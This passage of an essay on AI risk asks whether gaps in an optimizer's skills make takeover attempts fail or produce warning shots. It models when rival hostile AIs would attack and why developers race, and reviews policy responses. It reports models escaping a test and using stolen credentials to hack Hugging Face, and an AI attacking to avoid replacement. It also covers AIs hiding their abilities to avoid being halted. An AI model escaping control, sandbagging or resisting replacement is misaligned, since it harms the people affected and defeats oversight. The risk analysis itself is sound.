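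The proof rests on a result called "try everything". Suppose the agent stopped trying some plan. In one computable world, consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, trying the plan once more would bring the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to keep trying the plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. An agent that is optimal only on average over time meets almost the same fate.

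A sensible agent doesn't need a guarantee this strong. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it and accepted that he might be missing out. The theorem means that an agent in a dangerous world has to leave some options untested forever, and one of them may be the method it needed. It doesn't imply that a capable AI will destroy itself by experimenting, because it covers unlimited time and agents that can't rule out any computable world.

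A perfect planner will also give up on some harmless options. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until it switches permanently to 1 at an unknown step, and there is a 50% chance that it never switches. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never switch. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, so it stops for good, even if the action would have switched at the next step.

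Patience does help here. If each step's reward counted for 99.9% as much as the one before, another attempt at step 200 would be worth slightly more than 0.5, and the agent should try again. An agent with long-term goals will therefore be less quick to give up on options that start slowly, provided that a failed attempt sets it back only a little.

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a small simulated world with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore everything.

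The mentor has to be someone who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The trading system could learn from an experienced plant manager. An agent with a goal that nobody has achieved can still find mentors, but only for the parts that someone has done before.

### Do the missing skills come anyway?

A planner would need fewer risky experiments if the skills it lacked improved along with the ones it trained. Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether the missing skills would improve this way.

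The blogger titotal expects flaws outside an AI's domain to survive training, and compares such an AI to Bobby Fischer. Fischer was one of the best chess players in history, but he believed in wild conspiracy theories, and chess gave him no reason to stop. An AI could search for its own flaws, but only with the same flawed reasoning. If it were certain that the earth is flat, it would explain away every photograph from space. This is titotal's best answer to the escape argument, because it applies to a planner of any intelligence. The dogmatic prior is a mathematical version of the same problem, in which even 91% confidence in a belief stops the agent from gathering evidence against it.

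titotal adds that some skills are impossible to practise in advance. A robot that has read every manual on backflips will probably fall over on its first attempt, and no training data exist for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

The main reply is that developers will train AI in most of the skills that a bid for power needs, because running a multinational company also takes strategy, persuasion, engineering, computer security and control of physical equipment. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, except those that GPT-3 had already mastered or that neither model could do. An AI that understood its weaknesses could also choose a plan that doesn't require the skills it lacks, or persuade someone to train it in them.

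Some participants in the debate accept that skills improve together but still expect specialists to win. Triathletes are seldom the best in the world at running, cycling or swimming, and an AI that wanted power would have to compete with specialized AIs as well as people. This is a reason to doubt that one system will outperform all people and other AIs at everything, but a single general system could still be better than any human at each of the skills involved.

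Evidence from current models partly supports both positions. Gemini's quick improvement at visual puzzles fits the view that gaps close. But Claude Opus 4.7 did well with a simulated vending machine and badly with a simulated software company, so a broad label like "running a business" can make two jobs look more alike than they are. Someone seizing power also faces resistance and has to manage without much of what a company relies on, such as courts that enforce its contracts and staff who expect to be paid.

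A single gap in an agent's skills can greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each needing a different skill, and the agent gets one attempt at each. With a 95% chance at every step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. If its chance at one step is only 10%, it succeeds about 6% of the time. The agent can avoid most of this loss if it knows which step is weak and can replace it, so the dispute over skills is again about whether the agent knows its own limits.

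Developers could test how far skills carry over by training a model on most of the work of running a company, leaving out one part, such as negotiating with a hostile regulator, and measuring how much the model improves at that part anyway. If it improved almost as much there as on the rest, titotal's argument would be much weaker.

### Is there always a harder task?

The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that an agent of any ability can still fail, because there is always a harder task. It distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things, and holds that people gain knowledge mostly by trying things and recording what happened. Reading those records therefore reduces the number of failures a learner needs, but no records exist for an agent attempting something radically new.

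One commenter objected that existing knowledge contains a great deal of hidden know-how, so a clever enough reader could work out how to do many things nobody has done. AI's success in mathematics supports this, though mathematicians can check ideas without running physical experiments.

Another commenter expected mistakes almost to vanish at very high levels of intelligence, because an AI could practise in simulations. A simulation may contain millions of identical parts that obey the same few rules, so it takes relatively little data to get the rules right. The AI could then work up from atoms to molecules, cells, people and the world. This is plausible for a coating machine but much less so for a town council, whose members aren't identical and may change their behaviour when they learn that someone is predicting it. titotal, a computational physicist, points out that exact calculations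 become impossible for even a few atoms, so scientists have to use approximations and run experiments to find out whether those are good enough.

Another objection is that mistakes may not matter, because an agent's goal may be well below the limit of its abilities. Humans make mistakes on hard problems, as Andrew Wiles did in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they still easily outdo chimpanzees. This is a good answer for an agent with a fixed goal, which growing ability will eventually make easy, but a weaker one for an agent that raises its ambitions whenever it succeeds, because that agent keeps returning to the limit of its abilities.

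The agent might also get more than one attempt. One commenter imagined a problem that a person could reliably solve with a thousand years of thought and a hundred simultaneous first attempts, only one of which has to work. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. But copies of one agent share its habits and its model of the world. If there is a 50% chance that a shared false assumption makes all hundred plans fail, the chance of success falls to just under 50%, and another thousand copies would hardly raise it.

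## Would a trapped optimizer be less dangerous?

An agent that fails to reach its goal can still do a lot of damage on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol bankrupted its simulated software company in two runs out of three, but it was evidently still good at breaking into a real one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, GPT-5.6 Sol had helped it.

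### Failure without safety

When an agent fails because it sticks to old methods, the harm can be fairly mild. If the trading system treats its suppliers like shares, it loses the suppliers, and most of the harm falls on its own factory. People also know what fast trading can do and have rules for it. Overreach is more dangerous because other people may depend on the result. Suppose a system takes over a town's power supply because it estimates a 95% chance of success. If the true chance is 20%, it will cause blackouts four times out of five.

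But familiar methods can do serious harm too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a hypothetical trading agent that manipulates prices by setting off a worldwide financial crisis, all without leaving its domain. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, when the models used those skills on a real company. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information they needed for the task.

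A disaster may also need far fewer skills than a takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that an AI could be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. He distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, from a major strategic advantage, enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. One weak skill can ruin a long takeover plan, but an act of sabotage may not need that skill. If the sabotage takes two steps and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

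### Motive and capability

titotal nevertheless thinks that AI's limits will help people survive, and sorts AIs by whether they want to take over the world and whether they could.

| | Couldn't take over | Could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want to | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| Wants to | Warning shot | Human extinction |

A warning shot is a failed attack that alerts people to the danger. They can then guard against the tactics it used and put more money and effort into safety research, so the next AI is less likely to be hostile and less likely to succeed if it is. titotal expects nearly all AIs to fall in the left-hand column for a long time, because taking over the world is very hard and every AI will have flaws.

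In one of titotal's stories, only one AI in a million is friendly at first, but even fewer, one in a billion, could take over. Some of the hostile AIs rebel and fail, and governments respond with bans and heavy regulation. The share of friendly AIs rises to one in a thousand and then to half. The share that could take over stays at one in a billion because better security offsets the gains in capability.

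How reassuring this is depends on how many AIs there are. If each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over, the chance that at least one can is 0.1% among a million AIs and 63% among a billion. titotal doesn't present these figures as a forecast. Copies of one model wouldn't be independent, so they would add much less risk.

The Hugging Face hack doesn't fit neatly into the table. It served as a warning, but the models' goal seems to have been to complete a task rather than to take over anything, which makes them flawed tools. A warning can therefore come from an AI that isn't hostile. A hostile AI that knows it is too weak has good reason to wait, so it may give no warning.

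### Acting too early

Rivalry could force a weak AI to act anyway. titotal models AIs that each want to reshape the world in incompatible ways, so that only one can win. An AI's overall chance is roughly

(chance of defeating humanity) / (number of competing AIs)

Both numbers grow with time. In the table, the fast improver and the slow improver each start as a single AI with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. For the fast improver, this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of AIs grows by 50% a year. For the slow improver, the chance grows by 50% a year and the number of AIs doubles.

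| Year of attack | Fast improver's overall chance | Slow improver's overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

The slow improver should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. It should do so even if its initial chance of success were only one in 100,000. The fast improver should wait more than six years. In this model, the warnings come from weak AIs, and the most dangerous AIs look peaceful until they are nearly ready to attack.

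Sotala earlier described a similar scenario, which he called "the wars of the desperate AIs". He is less optimistic, because some of these AIs do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. The damage could also weaken the institutions that have to deal with the next AI.

One reader of titotal's model suggested that rival AIs might make a deal instead of fighting, for instance by dividing the world according to their strength. titotal thinks such alliances would be unstable. In titotal's example, two AIs that both wait get 50 each. If one strikes first, it gets 51 and the other gets 10, and if both strike, they get 20 each. Each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does. But when the other AI waits, striking gains only 1, so a small penalty for betrayal would make cooperation stable.

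Another reader doubted that a desperate attack would be a useful warning. The AI attacks because it expects a stronger AI to win soon. If the stronger AI is hostile, the warning probably comes too late, and if it is friendly, people didn't need the warning. The reader overlooked another reason titotal gives for desperation, that developers keep updating their software. An AI might attack because its developer is about to replace it with a version that has different goals. In that case, no other AI has to be close to taking over, so people might have years to respond.

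### After the warning

If a weak AI fails, somebody may build a stronger one. titotal replies that the failure changes what the stronger one will face. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each new generation of AI would triple that chance if nothing else changed. If people's response to each failure halves the next attempt's chance, the chance still grows by half each time, and the probability that at least one of the first ten attempts succeeds is 73%. If the response cuts the next attempt's chance to a quarter of what it would have been, the chance shrinks each time, and the total probability of a success stays below 4% however many attempts follow.

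Later AIs may learn from the failure as well. A public report on what went wrong helps other developers fix their systems, but it can also end up in the next model's training data.

How strongly people would respond is also uncertain. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), many researchers expect costly safety rules to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Soares is doubtful in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, pointing to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he had urged people to treat as practice for AI. The pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments kept funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. Only a few researchers had a stake in that work, while the economic pressure to develop AI is enormous.

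Commenters replied that governments had acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, and had dealt with the Y2K bug and insecure Soviet nuclear weapons before either caused a disaster. They suggested that governments are more likely to respond when the harm is sudden, could affect the decision-makers and has an obvious remedy. One defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Nuclear weapons also didn't make their owners rich, so countries had less to lose by limiting them.

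Tan gives a more formal reason for doubt. Two developers are racing to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI turns out to be safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both developers lose *D*. The expected payoffs are

going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival go first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The possible loss is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*. With a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, a developer will deploy for any prize above 12.5. If *D* is 100, a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize was above 62.5. If a warning shot then convinced everyone that *D* was 200, the planner's threshold would rise to 112.5, but the developers' would stay at 12.5. A developer who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's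 has even more reason to hurry.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a warning changes only the developers' estimate of the damage. If it also cuts their estimate of the chance of safety to 50%, their threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. The second is that a developer who waits can't prevent the disaster, because the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the developers decide before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the damage from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan also accepts that a warning would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise the developers' threshold to the planner's 62.5.

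The response to the Hugging Face hack has been mixed. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Within days, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing in September, however, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

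*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord committing them to several layers of controls and audits. Yet at the end of November no US federal law clearly required companies to report such an incident. A warning can also lead to the wrong rules. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

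### Disasters that need little competence

titotal's argument assumes that people would defeat a moderately capable AI. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay from 2026, questions this. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Most stories about AI takeover ask whether a brilliant AI could beat a reasonably competent civilization. The essay asks whether an AI only slightly better than people could cause a catastrophe in a civilization that responds badly to new threats.

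In its main example, such an AI works with human sympathizers on a dangerous virus. The work is slow, needs many experiments and is partly public. People notice, but those who object have no power, and those with power are busy or think the fears are exaggerated. Other examples include a government that orders a company to switch off its safety filters, and a company that rejects a safety method because it would raise costs by 2%.

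We can estimate how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose institutions have ten independent opportunities to stop an AI's plan. If they take each opportunity half the time, the plan gets through about once in 1,000 attempts. If they take each opportunity only 10% of the time, the same plan by an equally capable AI gets through about 35% of the time.

The essay argues that institutions perform poorly, citing anecdotes about blunders at AI companies. Even if every anecdote were true, together they couldn't show how often institutions fail, just as a list of collapsed firms can't show that success is risky. Fischer and Presta give better-documented examples. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took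 nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

These cases show that companies can be slow to report incidents. They are weaker evidence that institutions would let a catastrophe happen, because most of the known attacks didn't expose personal data, and a company has less reason to hurry when the harm is small. OpenAI has since apologized to Australia. It also published a report on the Hugging Face hack and allowed an outside investigation.

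One commenter on the essay pointed out that without superintelligence, a disaster is much less likely to kill everyone. It might instead wreck the chip factories and laboratories that AI development depends on, which would stop AI from getting stronger. That would still be terrible, but it would limit the danger. Another commenter expected the low-competence period to be temporary, with each generation of AI causing more chaos until one was just capable enough to take over.

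### How long would the limit last?

People may soon remove some of the limits on an optimizer's abilities, because the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete is doubling every few months. Limits that come from a lack of practice at rare or secret work could last longer.

Overconfidence is a special case because removing it has two opposite effects. Suppose each of 100 hostile AIs will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. Ninety of them have a true chance of 1%, and ten have a true chance of 40%. If they are all overconfident enough to attack, we expect 4.9 successes and 95.1 failures. If they all estimate their chances accurately, only the ten stronger ones attack, and we expect 4 successes and 6 failures.

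Better self-assessment slightly reduces the total danger here and prevents any damage that 89 failed attempts would have done. But the success rate per attempt rises from about 5% to 40%, and people get far fewer warnings. The 90 AIs that held back also still exist and may improve. If early failures would have led people to find and shut down the ten stronger AIs, the overconfident group would have been less dangerous overall. For an AI that isn't hostile, accurate self-assessment is much more clearly a benefit, because it mainly prevents accidents.

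### Judging a system by its record

A good record in one domain is weak evidence that a system will be competent or harmless in another. Suppose the trading system has made 3,000 independent trades without a serious incident. Its developers can be 95% confident that its rate of serious incidents is below about one in 1,000, if future trades resemble past ones. They can't use that record to estimate how often the system would cause an accident in a factory, such as releasing toxic solvent into a river, because it has never handled solvent.

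A clean record can also make people careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning an AI could make companies, governments and the public complacent. Before giving the trading system control of a factory, its developers would learn more by asking what harm its strongest skills could do there, and by starting it on a small production line where a failure would do little damage.

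A poor record doesn't prove that a system is safe either. The system may be bad at most things and still have the one or two skills needed to cause a disaster. Its poor results may also be deliberate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a world in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and lose little by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including those that share human goals.
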